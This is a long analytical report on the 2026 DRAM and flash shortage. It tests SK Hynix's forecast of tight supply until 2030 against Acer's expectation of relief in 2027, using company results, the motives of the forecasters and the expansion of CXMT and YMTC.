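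If the contracts hold, they would shift the effects of a downturn to other buyers. For example, if SK Hynix can make 100 units and has sold 50 under contract, and total demand falls from 110 to 90, the contract customers still take their 50. Demand from other buyers falls from 60 to 40, but SK Hynix has 50 units left to sell them. The surplus is 10% of total output but 20% of the output not under contract, where prices would fall furthest. Smaller PC and module makers could then get cheap memory while cloud providers were still paying the prices they had agreed in 2026.

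Samsung, the largest memory maker, has signed similar contracts but made a shorter forecast. On 29 October it said that, based on the views of several research firms, supply would stay tight in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). It had signed agreements with ten large customers, was negotiating with ten more and aimed to have 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity under contract. Samsung's forecast does not contradict SK Hynix's, but it ends two years earlier, even though the two companies share many customers.

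### How fast SK Hynix is expanding

SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion won in 2025, and significantly more in 2027. In August its board approved investments of about 54.3 trillion won through 2031, including 35.2 trillion won for a second phase of factory construction in South Korea. The table shows its main projects. The dates are from the text above and Evertiq's report, and the sums are from *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토* (권, 2026).

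| Project | Planned timing | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| M15X factory, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly for HBM4 | Not given |
| Yongin cluster | First phase in full operation in 2027 | 600 trillion won for the whole cluster |
| M17 factory, Cheongju | Clean rooms to open in stages | Not given |
| Packaging plant, Indiana | Volume production in the third quarter of 2029 | About $4 billion |
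| New cluster, south-western Korea | Part of a five-year national plan | 400 trillion won |

The two largest sums, which total 1,000 trillion won, are a poor guide to supply before 2030 because they would take 25 years to spend at the 2026 rate. The Indiana plant will package and test wafers made in South Korea, so it will not add any DRAM wafers. M15X and the first phase of Yongin are most likely to affect the market soon. Yongin is due to reach full operation in 2027, which Kwak expects to be the industry's worst year for supply, while Chen expects relief that year.

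The south-western cluster is part of a South Korean government plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years, which means growth of about 15% a year. Samsung is also due to invest 400 trillion won there. If the plan stays on schedule, much of the new capacity should arrive by 2031, which is consistent with the market coming into balance after 2030. If AI demand had slowed by then, the makers would be left with a great deal of capacity, and Yang and Li report that this prospect has worried some investors.

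SK Hynix is protecting itself against that outcome. According to 권 and 박, it will construct the buildings at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install machinery only as demand requires. This is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain market, but it weakens one of the reasons for the forecast. A company with finished buildings can add capacity much faster than one that has yet to build, so construction times will limit supply less in 2029 than they do in 2026. SK Hynix's output by then will depend partly on when it chooses to equip those buildings.

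Expansion also depends on money from investors. SK Hynix had planned to list shares in Solidigm, its American flash-memory subsidiary, partly to pay for more production. It dropped the plan in October because of turbulent markets and falling chip shares. If doubts about AI keep financing expensive, they could slow the growth of supply as well as demand.

### Micron and Adata

Micron has been less definite about when the shortage will end. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June 2026 that it was unclear when supply would catch up with demand, according to 杨. The technology site tbreak reported that he expected the shortage to last through 2027 and ease in 2028, at least two years before SK Hynix's date. The two reports are compatible if he meant that the shortage would become less severe in 2028 without ending. Micron is also preparing for a long period of growth, and in July it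 raised its planned investment in the United States from $200 billion to more than $250 billion over the years to 2035.

Adata's chairman made the longest forecast of all, predicting ten more years of shortage. Adata can see how hard it is to buy chips today, but it does not build memory factories or sign supply agreements with cloud providers on SK Hynix's scale. Its experience as a buyer is useful evidence about the present market but provides very little evidence about the 2030s.

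## Do memory makers gain by predicting a long shortage?

Most of the companies forecasting a long shortage earn more while it lasts. Morales reports a blunt version of Chen's accusation, in which memory makers talk about 2030 to protect their margins. There is strong evidence that they profit when customers believe them, but much less that they exaggerate.

### How a shortage forecast changes what buyers do

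A PC maker that expects memory to get scarcer has good reason to hold more stock and to sign a contract early, even at a high price, because waiting could leave it without chips. Suppose PC makers normally keep eight weeks' worth of memory and raise that to ten over a 13-week quarter. They have to order 15 weeks' worth that quarter, about 15% more than usual, even if they sell no more PCs. The forecast has then helped to cause the predicted shortage for that quarter. If they later go back to eight weeks' worth over a quarter, they order only 11 weeks' worth in that quarter.

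Some buyers did stock up in 2026. Quartr's *ASUS (2357) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that the PC maker held NT$339.9 billion of inventory and averaged 154 days of stock. It describes the inventory as strategic stockpiling for the second half of the year. By November, Phison had secured 70% of the NAND flash it needed for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged inventory*. Prices had been rising for a year, so both companies had reason to stock up without SK Hynix's forecast.

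Buyers also have trouble checking what suppliers tell them. The chairman of MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and graphics cards, said in June that memory makers were telling customers each month how much they could deliver that month, according to TechNews' *微星徐祥：記憶體供貨能見度僅一個月，PC 漲價效應第三季見真章* (2026). This made it hard for MSI to quote prices to business customers, and a company that knows its supply only a month ahead has to rely on others for forecasts for 2028.

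Each cloud provider knows how many data centres it plans to build, but not what the others plan. SK Hynix receives orders from many of them, so it may well have better information about total demand than any single customer. It also has a reason to present that information favourably.

Module makers have an even simpler incentive, because they profit when prices rise while they hold inventory. Adata made a record profit in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of rising prices and aggressive buying, according to DIGITIMES's *Adata profit surges tenfold on memory shortages and AI demand*. *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Adata's chairman, Chen Li-bai, made his ten-year forecast in July and thought an AI bubble was unlikely to burst before 2030. Customers who believed him would have had good reason to buy from Adata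 sooner.

### SK Hynix's profits and share sale

SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), an operating margin of 80%. A year earlier, it had revenue of 24.4 trillion won and an operating profit of 11.4 trillion won, according to its results release. Revenue rose by about 80 trillion won, while operating costs rose by about 8 trillion won.

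Profits this high depend heavily on prices. If SK Hynix had sold the same products at half the price with the same costs, its operating profit would have been 63% lower, at 31 trillion won. A 1% change in price changes quarterly profit by about 1 trillion won, so a forecast that made customers slightly less willing to bargain would be very valuable. Micron has a similar interest. Its net profit rose to 15 times the previous year's level in the three months to 28 May 2026, reaching $28.2 billion on revenue of $41.5 billion, according to Yicai's *Micron's Strong Results Send Chinese Memory Chip Stocks to Record Highs* (2026).

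SK Hynix was also selling shares that summer. On 9 July it priced 177.9 million American depositary receipts, which let US investors trade foreign shares, at $149 each. Each extra dollar on the price brought in about $178 million more. The sale raised $26.5 billion, Fortune (2026) reports. Gordon (2026) calls it the largest US listing by a foreign company and the second-largest share sale in American history.

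Investors pay more for a company if they expect its high profits to last. Suppose a memory maker earns $10 a share in a year of shortage and $2 in a normal year. Over five years it earns $18 a share if the shortage ends after one year and $42 if it ends after four. New Kerala (2026) reported in June that US investors increasingly saw memory as a critical part of AI rather than a cyclical commodity, and that a Nasdaq listing could help SK Hynix obtain a higher valuation. *SK Hynix seeks access to AI investors in $29 billion U.S. listing* (Lipschultz, Wittenstein and Shen, 2026) describes the listing as a way to compete for investors as well as raise cash.

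The timing fits this motive only partly. SK Hynix filed confidentially for the listing in March, the same month Chey Tae-won first said the shortage could last through 2030. But Kwak gave the interviews in which he looked "beyond 2030" on 10 July, after the company had set the share price. The interviews may have helped the shares close 12.8% higher on their first day of trading, but they could not have increased the proceeds from the listing.

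The share sale can't be the only reason for the forecast, because SK Hynix repeated it in August and October, after the sale. By late October the company was also planning to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, having announced a 40 trillion won buyback earlier in the year, according to Ganglani. A company pays more to buy back its shares when investors are optimistic. Negotiations with customers are a more lasting motive, because SK Hynix was still discussing long-term agreements in October.

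### What a shortage forecast costs the makers

A forecast of lasting scarcity also encourages competitors. Shares in several Chinese memory companies jumped after Micron published its results in June. Yicai reports one-day gains of 15.1% for Biwin Storage and 9.9% for the chip designer GigaDevice. Higher share prices make it easier for these companies to raise money, and the same investor enthusiasm could help CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, pay for factories.

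This harm comes later, though. A memory maker that talks up the shortage can charge more next quarter, while a rival convinced by the forecast needs years to build a factory. Executives who care mainly about the next two years might still consider the prediction worth making.

Customers react faster than rivals do. At a press event in Berlin in early September, Chen said that about half of the customers in Acer's sales channels were choosing lower specifications and another 20 to 30% were putting off purchases until prices fell, according to 三立新聞網. A memory maker loses sales in both cases. High prices probably cause most of this, but a forecast that they will last gives PC makers a reason to redesign their products around less memory.

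SK Hynix's heavy spending on new capacity is a better reason to take it seriously. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to its filing, the company planned to use the proceeds of its share sale for expansion and advanced equipment, including extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The $26.5 billion it raised equals nearly 90% of its minimum planned investment for 2026. If SK Hynix privately expected a glut, spending this much would be unwise, because the added capacity would make the glut worse.

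SK Hynix could easily absorb the loss if its forecast were wrong, however. Its minimum investment for 2026 is less than half of its operating profit for the third quarter alone, and two-fifths of what it plans to return to shareholders. New factories could pay for themselves even if the shortage ended in 2028. The spending suggests SK Hynix expects several good years, but it is weak evidence that the company is confident the shortage will last until 2030.

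Not all sellers predict ever-higher prices. DIGITIMES's *記憶體價格高原期？* (2026) reports that in November the chairman of Transcend, a Taiwanese module maker, expected prices to level off for the time being, and that the chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker Winbond had urged restraint on both prices and profits. Samsung has as much reason as SK Hynix to predict a long shortage, but its forecast of tight supply goes only as far as 2028.

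Buyers disagree too. *Lenovo Warns High Memory Prices Are The "New Normal" Through 2030* (NewMaxx, 2026) relays the PC maker's warning that prices may never return to their levels of early 2025. The forecast seems to weaken Lenovo's position in price negotiations, which makes it somewhat more believable. But Lenovo may also want its own customers to accept higher PC prices, which would give it a reason to predict a long shortage.

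### Acer has interests too

Acer buys memory and would benefit if suppliers expected prices to fall. A supplier that thinks its chips will be worth less next quarter has reason to accept a lower offer now. One PC maker's opinion probably has little effect on a market where cloud providers buy so much, but Chen has an obvious reason to give it.

Acer's thin margins add to the pressure. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of NT$1.78 billion on revenue of NT$85.3 billion, a margin of 2.1% (Acer, 2026). The goods it sold cost it about NT$75.6 billion. If that cost had been 2.4% higher and Acer couldn't have raised its prices, it would have made no operating profit.

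So far, Acer has been able to pass on its costs. Its second-quarter net income was double the figure a year earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *Acer's 3Q26 net income hits five-year high* that it rose 92.3% in the third quarter, and that gross, operating and net margins improved. In December the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (2026) cited analysts who said Acer had raised its prices by more than 20% and who expected its gross margin for the year to rise to 11.6%. These results give some support to Pan Chien-cheng's jibe that only Acer wasn't suffering.

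Fear of shortages also helped Acer's sales. Consumers hurried to buy PCs before prices rose, and Acer had its best May revenue in 13 years, according to *消費者搶買PC！ 宏碁5月營收創13年同期新高* (卓, 2026). Predicting lower prices could hurt Acer's sales, since customers who believe Chen may wait until late 2027 to buy. But he also said prices would keep rising until early 2027, which gives customers a reason to buy now.

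Acer's inventory further complicates its interests. Acer's *2026 First Quarter Earnings* (2026) shows inventories of NT$77.7 billion at the end of March, up 74% from a year earlier, while quarterly revenue grew only 18%. Short-term loans rose from NT$6.6 billion to NT$23.8 billion over the same year, so Acer probably borrowed to pay for some of the stock. In June, DIGITIMES reported that inventory had reached a record.

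Acer's March inventory would have lasted almost 16 weeks, based on the cost of the goods it sold in the first quarter, up from 10 to 11 weeks a year earlier. Chen said in September that Acer held slightly more than its usual six to eight weeks of inventory. His figure may cover only PCs or exclude some subsidiaries, because the accounts show more than 10 weeks even in early 2025.

A company with this much stock doesn't want prices to collapse straight away. If memory and SSDs made up a quarter of the March inventory (an invented share), a 10% fall in their prices would reduce the cost of replacing them by NT$1.9 billion, almost as much as Acer's second-quarter net income of NT$2.17 billion. Acer would not necessarily record a loss, because it might still sell the finished PCs at a profit, but a competitor with newer, cheaper parts could undercut it.

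Acer would do best if prices stayed high until it had used up its expensive stock and then fell. Chen forecasts something close to this, with PC prices rising into early 2027 and falling later that year. His interests are therefore a reason to check his forecast as carefully as SK Hynix's, but not a stronger reason to reject it.

### The booms of 2016–2019 and 2020–2023

Memory makers have been through two complete cycles since 2016. Prices and profits climbed until 2018 and then collapsed. They rose again during the pandemic, when people bought computers to work and study at home, and collapsed in 2022 and 2023. The table shows SK Hynix's operating result for the third quarter of each year, with the 2019 figure calculated from the growth the company reported in 2020.

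| Third quarter | Operating result (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.47 |
| 2019 | about 0.47 |
| 2020 | 1.30 |
| 2021 | 4.17 |
| 2022 | 1.66 |
| 2023 | −1.8 |
| 2024 | 7.03 |
| 2025 | 11.38 |
| 2026 | 83.3 |

SK Hynix's profit in the third quarter of 2018 set a record that stood for six years, according to a company release reprinted by TechPowerUp. A year later, profit was 93% lower. It then recovered slowly to 1.30 trillion won, Minwoo Lee reported in *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit 1.2997 Trillion KRW... Up 175% YoY*. By the third quarter of 2021, it had more than tripled to 4.17 trillion won, Gong reported in *SK Hynix Reports Q3 Operating Profit of 4.1718 Trillion KRW*.

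The second downturn took longer to reach its lowest point. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2022 was 60.3% lower than a year earlier, while revenue was only 7% lower, according to Lee Jung-yoon's *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit Down 60.3% YoY*. Higher costs account for about two-thirds of that drop in profit, and lower revenue for the rest. A year later the company lost 1.8 trillion won, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. Third-quarter figures alone can miss the exact peaks and troughs, but both booms clearly ended within a few years.

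These results don't prove that memory makers exaggerated. Chen's accusation is about what executives said, and the accounts would show the same crash whether they were honestly mistaken or deliberately deceptive. Proving a habit of exaggeration would require both the forecasts that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron gave customers near each peak and the profits that followed. The industry's pattern of overbuilding during booms suggests honest mistakes, because a company that knows a shortage is about to end has little reason to build factories for it. That pattern should make customers wary of even sincere long forecasts.

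SK Hynix's statements during the current boom have held up well so far. In October 2024 it stressed that demand for AI memory remained strong, and its third-quarter profit rose by 62% over the following year. Its October 2025 forecast of tight HBM supply was, if anything, too cautious. But the 2024 statement described demand at the time, and the 2025 forecast covered only about two years, so neither shows how well SK Hynix can predict four years ahead.

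Anyone who relied on the earlier cycles would have made a worse forecast. SK Hynix's profit had passed its 2018 record by the third quarter of 2024, so they would have predicted a collapse within a year or two. Two years after that quarter, profit was almost 12 times as high.

Two cycles are too few for a precise prediction. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases by adding one to the number of times something has happened, adding two to the number of chances it had, and dividing the first by the second. With two crashes after two booms, the rule gives a three in four chance that the next boom will also end in a crash. This estimate assumes that the current boom resembles the earlier ones, and it doesn't give a date, so a crash in 2031 would fit both the historical pattern and SK Hynix's forecast.

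There are good reasons to think this boom differs from the others. AI data centres now drive demand, and SK Hynix's long-term agreements could slow a fall in its revenue. Margins are also far higher. SK Hynix kept about 35% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2021, so a price fall of that size would have wiped out the profit if costs and sales volumes had stayed the same. In the third quarter of 2026, prices would have had to fall by 80% to wipe it out. Losses would therefore not force memory makers to reduce supply until prices had fallen a long way.

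### What would show that the forecast is wrong

SK Hynix gains when customers expect a long shortage, whether or not they are right. Its motive is a good reason to look for other evidence, but is not enough to determine whether the shortage will last until 2030.

The forecast would be wrong if supply caught up with demand well before the end of 2030. The clearest sign would be several quarters in which contract prices for server DRAM and HBM fell, memory makers' inventories grew, and customers received everything they ordered. Any one of these changes could be misleading by itself. Prices can fall from a record while memory is still scarce, inventories can grow before a product launch, and a supplier can fill every order because high prices have driven customers away. If all three changes happened together and lasted for a year, it would be hard to argue that demand still exceeded supply.

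Cheaper PC memory alone would not be enough to show that SK Hynix's forecast was wrong, because the forecast covers the whole market and much of the demand comes from servers. Finished factory buildings standing empty for lack of orders would be much better evidence.

Dishonesty would be harder to show, because it depends on what SK Hynix believed when it made the forecast. Internal plans that assumed a surplus in 2029 would be strong evidence. So would contracts in which the company accepted low minimum prices for the later years in return for guaranteed orders, because a seller sure of a shortage would not need to give up much to secure those orders.

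According to 杨, SK Hynix has signed more long-term contracts partly to guard against a possible oversupply. This suggests that the company is less certain about the years to 2030 than its public statements imply. It does not contradict the forecast, because sensible companies protect themselves even against events they think unlikely.

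## How much memory Chinese makers can add

Chen's prediction of relief in 2027 depends above all on Chinese factories. CXMT matters most because it is the only Chinese company that already makes DRAM in large volumes. YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), which makes NAND flash, plans to start making DRAM too.

### CXMT's factories

CXMT runs two factories in Hefei, in eastern China, and one in Beijing. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, put their capacity at 320,000 wafers a month in July 2026, while TrendForce (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 300,000. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026) relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will add about 85,000 wafers a month during 2026, more than SK Hynix (60,000), Micron (30,000) or Samsung (15,000) will add. CXMT would then have about 350,000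 by the end of the year, close to Micron's total and up from an implied 265,000 or so at the end of 2025. Morningstar, an investment-research firm, expects 325,000 by the end of 2026.

| Date | CXMT's capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 265,000 |
| Mid-2026 | 300,000–320,000 |
| End of 2026 | 325,000–350,000 |
| 2027 (planned) | 420,000 |
| 2030 | 640,000–950,000 |

The figure for 2027 comes from Counterpoint Research, which also reports that CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035. The upper figure for 2030 comes from a Citrini Research model reported by Tom's Hardware, and is probably too high because it nearly matches CXMT's own target for 2035.

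Most of the growth in 2027 should come from CXMT's new factory in Shanghai, which is two to three times the size of its Hefei headquarters. CXMT planned to start installing machinery there in late 2026 and begin volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. The factory will probably not reach full capacity by mid-2027, when Chen expects the new supply to be available.

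CXMT is also building in Hefei, and in August it was discussing another factory in Yizhuang, south-east of central Beijing. Reuters estimated that all these projects could raise its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month, but funding talks for the Yizhuang factory were at an early stage. Even by Chen's rule that a factory takes one and a half to two years, a plant started at the end of 2026 would produce nothing before mid-2028.

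Money is less of a constraint than it was. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai in July 2026. That would not pay for a whole factory, since a new DRAM plant can cost more than $10 billion. The share prospectus also assigns 29.5 billion yuan to research and to upgrades of existing technology and production lines. But TrendForce (2026) reported that CXMT expected a net profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier. CXMT can spend its profits from the shortage on new factories, which may help to end the shortage.

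### Its share of world output

CXMT's share of the DRAM market has roughly doubled in a year. It had 3.97% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to an unofficial English translation of its December 2025 draft prospectus, published by saranormous. TrendForce put its share at 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026. Its share of bits is higher, at about 9% according to Counterpoint Research, presumably because its rivals sell more HBM and other expensive products.

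Analysts disagree about how fast CXMT's share will grow. Counterpoint Research expects it to have 11% of world bits by 2028, while the Japanese bank Nomura expects its share of output to rise from about 10% to 18% by the end of that year. If world output grows by 25% a year, CXMT will provide about one-seventh of the growth between mid-2026 and the end of 2028 under Counterpoint's forecast, and nearly 30% under Nomura's.

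CXMT has a much more ambitious target of 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026). If that share is measured in bits and world output grows by 25% a year, CXMT would have to make seven or eight times as much memory in 2030 as in 2026. Even if it doubled its wafer capacity, each wafer would have to hold about four times as many bits.

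### YMTC

YMTC made 11.8% of the world's NAND flash bits in 2025, according to a UBS estimate cited by AI CERTs. It is building a third factory in Wuhan and expects to use about half of it for DRAM, so only the other half would add to the supply of SSDs. Citrini projects that the factory will process about 50,000 DRAM wafers a month.

The opening date for YMTC's new factories is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives 2027, but Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) cites a DIGITIMES report that new YMTC capacity was unlikely before 2028. YMTC's flash factories are therefore unlikely to bring down SSD prices by the middle of 2027. For DRAM, 2028 seems the safer estimate, because YMTC has little experience of making it and will need time to get customers' approval.

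### What CXMT sells and how good it is

CXMT mainly makes DDR5, LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X. Counterpoint Research expects these newer types to approach 75% of its output. CXMT stopped making its own DDR4 in late 2024, according to the draft prospectus. It is unclear from the wording whether CXMT makes DDR4 for other companies, but its expansion is unlikely to explain the DDR4 surplus that Chen described in September.

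The company is also moving towards server products, which rose from 8.4% of its revenue in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. More of its new output may therefore go to data centres than Chen's argument about PC prices implies.

CXMT's chips work well enough for ordinary PCs but take up more silicon than its foreign competitors' chips. An analyst at the Chinese consultancy ZICC told Caixin Global (2025) that CXMT's DDR5 met mainstream benchmarks but that its manufacturing process lagged behind its foreign competitors'. In early 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, examined a 16-gigabit CXMT DDR5 chip. The chip measured 67 square millimetres and held 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, TechPowerUp reported. TechInsights judged CXMT to be about three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in manufacturing.

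Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, appears to be a smaller problem. TechPowerUp reports that CXMT's DDR5 yield had passed 90% by late 2024, only two or three percentage points below Samsung's. But SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its larger rivals'. If the reported yield is right, most of that difference must come from fitting fewer bits on each wafer or spending more to process it.

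### The new production platform

On 20 September 2026, the day after Chen spoke, CXMT announced that its fifth-generation manufacturing process, G5, had entered mass production. Nordqvist (2026), in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, reports that a G5 wafer holds at least 50% more 8-gigabit dies (individual chips) than a wafer on the previous platform. CXMT also introduced two LPDDR5X products with 24-gigabit dies, which hold 50% more data than their predecessors.

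These are gross dies, which include the ones that will fail testing. If the old process put 1,000 dies on a wafer and 90% worked, it would make 900 usable chips. G5 would put 1,500 on a wafer of the same size, but if only 60% worked, it would also make 900. CXMT did not disclose its yield, costs, production volume or orders, so it is impossible to tell how much usable memory the new process has added.

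Getting the process into production is still an achievement. In early 2025 TechInsights expected only samples in the second half of 2026, and DIGITIMES warned that yields might suffer because CXMT lacked the most advanced printing machines. CXMT works around this with quadruple patterning, a series of deposition and etching steps that turns each printed line into four finer ones. The extra steps take time and make defects more likely. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026) reports that CXMT reached a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 11.95 nanometres in the memory array.

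The first G5 products are mainly for phones. China Daily's *CXMT mass-producing G5 DRAM as new 24Gb chips reach flagship phones* (2026) reports that they are already reaching expensive phones. G5 will help PC makers most once CXMT uses it to make DDR5.

### A supply calculation

CXMT's planned increase from 320,000 to 420,000 wafers a month sounds large, but those wafers hold fewer bits than its rivals' do. A rough estimate of what they would add to world supply needs several assumptions:

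- Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together process 1.95 million DRAM wafers a month. This follows from Morningstar's estimate that CXMT's 325,000 will be about one-sixth of their combined capacity. The calculation leaves out smaller producers.
- A CXMT wafer yields 60% as many bits as the average wafer at those three companies. CXMT has 16% as many wafers as they do but, with 9% of world bits, makes only about 10% as much memory. The true ratio may be higher, because CXMT has grown so fast that chips from its newest wafers may not have reached customers when Counterpoint Research counted its share.
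- All 100,000 extra wafers are available for a full year and go into conventional DRAM.
- Demand exceeds supply by 10% at the start. This number is invented, because there is no reliable public estimate of the shortfall.
- Demand grows by 25% a year, the rate that SK Hynix expects the industry to be able to meet in 2027.

The extra wafers would then be equivalent to 60,000 of the larger makers' wafers. World output before the expansion is equivalent to 2.142 million (1.95 million plus 60% of 320,000), so CXMT would add 2.8%. That would cover a little over a quarter of the assumed shortfall, or about six weeks of demand growth.

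The extra wafers would cover more of the growth in demand if demand grew more slowly. Forecasts by the research firm Omdia in CXMT's draft prospectus imply that demand for DRAM bits will grow by about 15% in 2027. At that rate, the wafers would cover nearly ten weeks of growth. But Omdia made those forecasts before most of 2026's price rises, and they may underestimate demand from AI.

G5 could matter more than the new factories. The table shows the effect if G5 wafers hold 50% more bits with no loss of yield, which is an optimistic assumption.

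| Change at CXMT | Increase in world DRAM bits |
|---|---|
| 100,000 extra wafers at current density | 2.8% |
| 100,000 extra wafers, all on G5 | 4.2% |
| Existing 320,000 wafers converted to G5 | 4.5% |
| All 420,000 wafers on G5 | 8.7% |

An 8.7% increase would remove most of the assumed shortfall, but it equals only about four months of demand growth at 25% a year. CXMT is also unlikely to convert every line by the end of 2027. Converting a line usually means stopping some of its machines for a time, so output falls before it rises.

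The size of the DDR5 chip that TechInsights examined provides a rough check. About 970 of these chips fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, and with a 90% yield they hold about 1,750 GB. A hundred thousand wafers a month would produce 2.1 billion GB a year, or 4.4% of the demand that Omdia forecast for 2027. But the same method implies that CXMT's existing factories will make about 16% of the world's bits in 2026, far above the 9% that Counterpoint Research counted. The 2.8% estimate is therefore more believable for wafers made with current technology.

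Even 2.8% more supply could noticeably lower prices, because demand responds so little to price. If customers buy 1% more for each 10% fall in price (an invented figure), the price would have to drop by about a quarter before they bought all the extra memory. That assumes nothing else changes, but a few weeks of growth in AI demand could absorb the same amount. DRAM prices have more than tripled in 2026, even though SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month during the year, which by the same method would raise world supply by about 2.4%.

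SK Hynix may also have counted these wafers already, since its 25% growth estimate for the industry in 2027 presumably includes CXMT. In that case, the Chinese expansion would prove the forecast wrong only if it turned out larger than SK Hynix expects.

CXMT could make a bigger difference by 2030. If it doubles its capacity to 640,000 wafers a month and makes them all on G5, it will add 18% to the world's 2026 output. Citrini's 950,000 wafers would add 31%. From 2026 to 2030, demand would grow by 88% at the average rate in Omdia's forecasts and by 144% at 25% a year. CXMT would therefore meet between an eighth and a little over a third of the growth. Chinese supply makes a shortage until 2030 less likely, but Chen's claim that it is impossible also depends on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron expanding.

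### Access to chipmaking tools

American export controls keep CXMT from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. So far, this seems to have limited the bits on each wafer more than the number of wafers. CXMT added more capacity than any of its rivals in 2026, which it could hardly have done if it had been unable to buy machinery.

Tighter controls could change that, because the Shanghai and Hefei factories still need equipment. Shilov says access to advanced tools is the main bottleneck for CXMT's plans. Nomura estimates that embargoes on equipment and materials would cut CXMT's profit in 2027 and 2028 by 30 to 33%.

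Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT is testing Chinese-made tools to reduce the risk. The company is also working on designs that need less advanced lithography, such as upright transistors and wafers bonded on top of each other. Counterpoint Research thinks these could eventually put CXMT ahead of rivals that want to keep using their existing equipment. Neither design is likely to affect memory supply in 2027.

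### Foreign buyers and the Pentagon's list

The US Department of Defense lists CXMT and YMTC as companies it believes support China's military. The listing does not bar American companies from buying their chips. According to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026), Apple needs no formal approval to buy them but risks a political backlash. AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026) reports that CXMT sued the Pentagon in August over the listing.

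The listing worries even a buyer as large as Apple. By early July, Apple was negotiating with both Chinese companies for chips to put in devices sold in China, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, had asked Trump administration officials for support. Some officials objected. *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that testing had begun. *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (iClarified, 2026) says the tests covered iPhones and MacBooks and that Apple was still seeking the White House's approval in August. These talks and tests do not commit Apple to buying the chips.

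Counterpoint Research reports that CXMT began entering the supply chains of PC makers outside China in mid-2025. Its PC and server chips are reaching global manufacturers, though the company was still waiting for large orders in July 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a DIGITIMES report that customers had booked CXMT's output through the end of 2027, with Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple ahead of smaller buyers. If that is right, a small PC maker can't count on CXMT for extra chips next year.

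Overseas sales, excluding Hong Kong, provided only 3% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. But CXMT can affect world prices without exporting much. DRAM follows common technical standards, so a Chinese laptop maker can switch to CXMT, which leaves more Korean chips for other buyers. China buys more than a quarter of the world's DRAM by value, so CXMT has plenty of room to replace imports. If Apple used CXMT chips only in China, it could use more of its Korean memory elsewhere.

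### Chinese AI companies and HBM

China's own AI companies will take some of the new memory. Tencent, which runs WeChat, signed a $3 billion deal with CXMT in June. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, agreed in July to buy more than $7 billion of server DRAM from CXMT over five years, or about $1.4 billion a year. That is small compared with the $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion profit CXMT expected for the first half of 2026.

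These purchases help other buyers if ByteDance and Tencent would otherwise have bought the same amount from Samsung or SK Hynix, but not if they use CXMT's chips in additional data centres that they could not otherwise have equipped. Morningstar expects that Chinese internet companies will have to buy some memory from CXMT while continuing to buy from foreign makers. A TrendForce analyst told Yicai Global that servers account for 60 to 65% of the DRAM market and will reach 70% by 2027, so CXMT has good reason to put data centres ahead of PCs.

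Making HBM could also take wafers away from PC memory. Chinese AI chip designers such as Huawei need a domestic source, and Counterpoint Research thinks CXMT could earn $2 billion a year from HBM by 2028. But SemiAnalysis estimates that only about a quarter of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks work. CXMT's final share prospectus includes no dedicated HBM project, although the company could pay for one from the roughly 28 billion yuan it set aside as working capital.

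If CXMT used 20,000 of its 100,000 extra wafers for HBM, its expansion would add conventional DRAM equal to 2.2% of world output instead of 2.8%. The reduction would be greater if the Chinese government pressed CXMT to supply memory for more Chinese AI chips. CXMT's poor yields make a large move into HBM unlikely in 2027, which would leave more conventional DRAM for PC makers.

### Whether Chinese memory is cheaper

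Tom's Hardware found that DDR5 kits with CXMT chips sell for about the same as kits with chips from the three largest makers, even though early tests showed that the CXMT kits run poorly above their rated speed. A memory merchant told Yicai Global that CXMT can charge this much mainly because supply is tight, and that it may struggle to do so if foreign makers return to consumer products.

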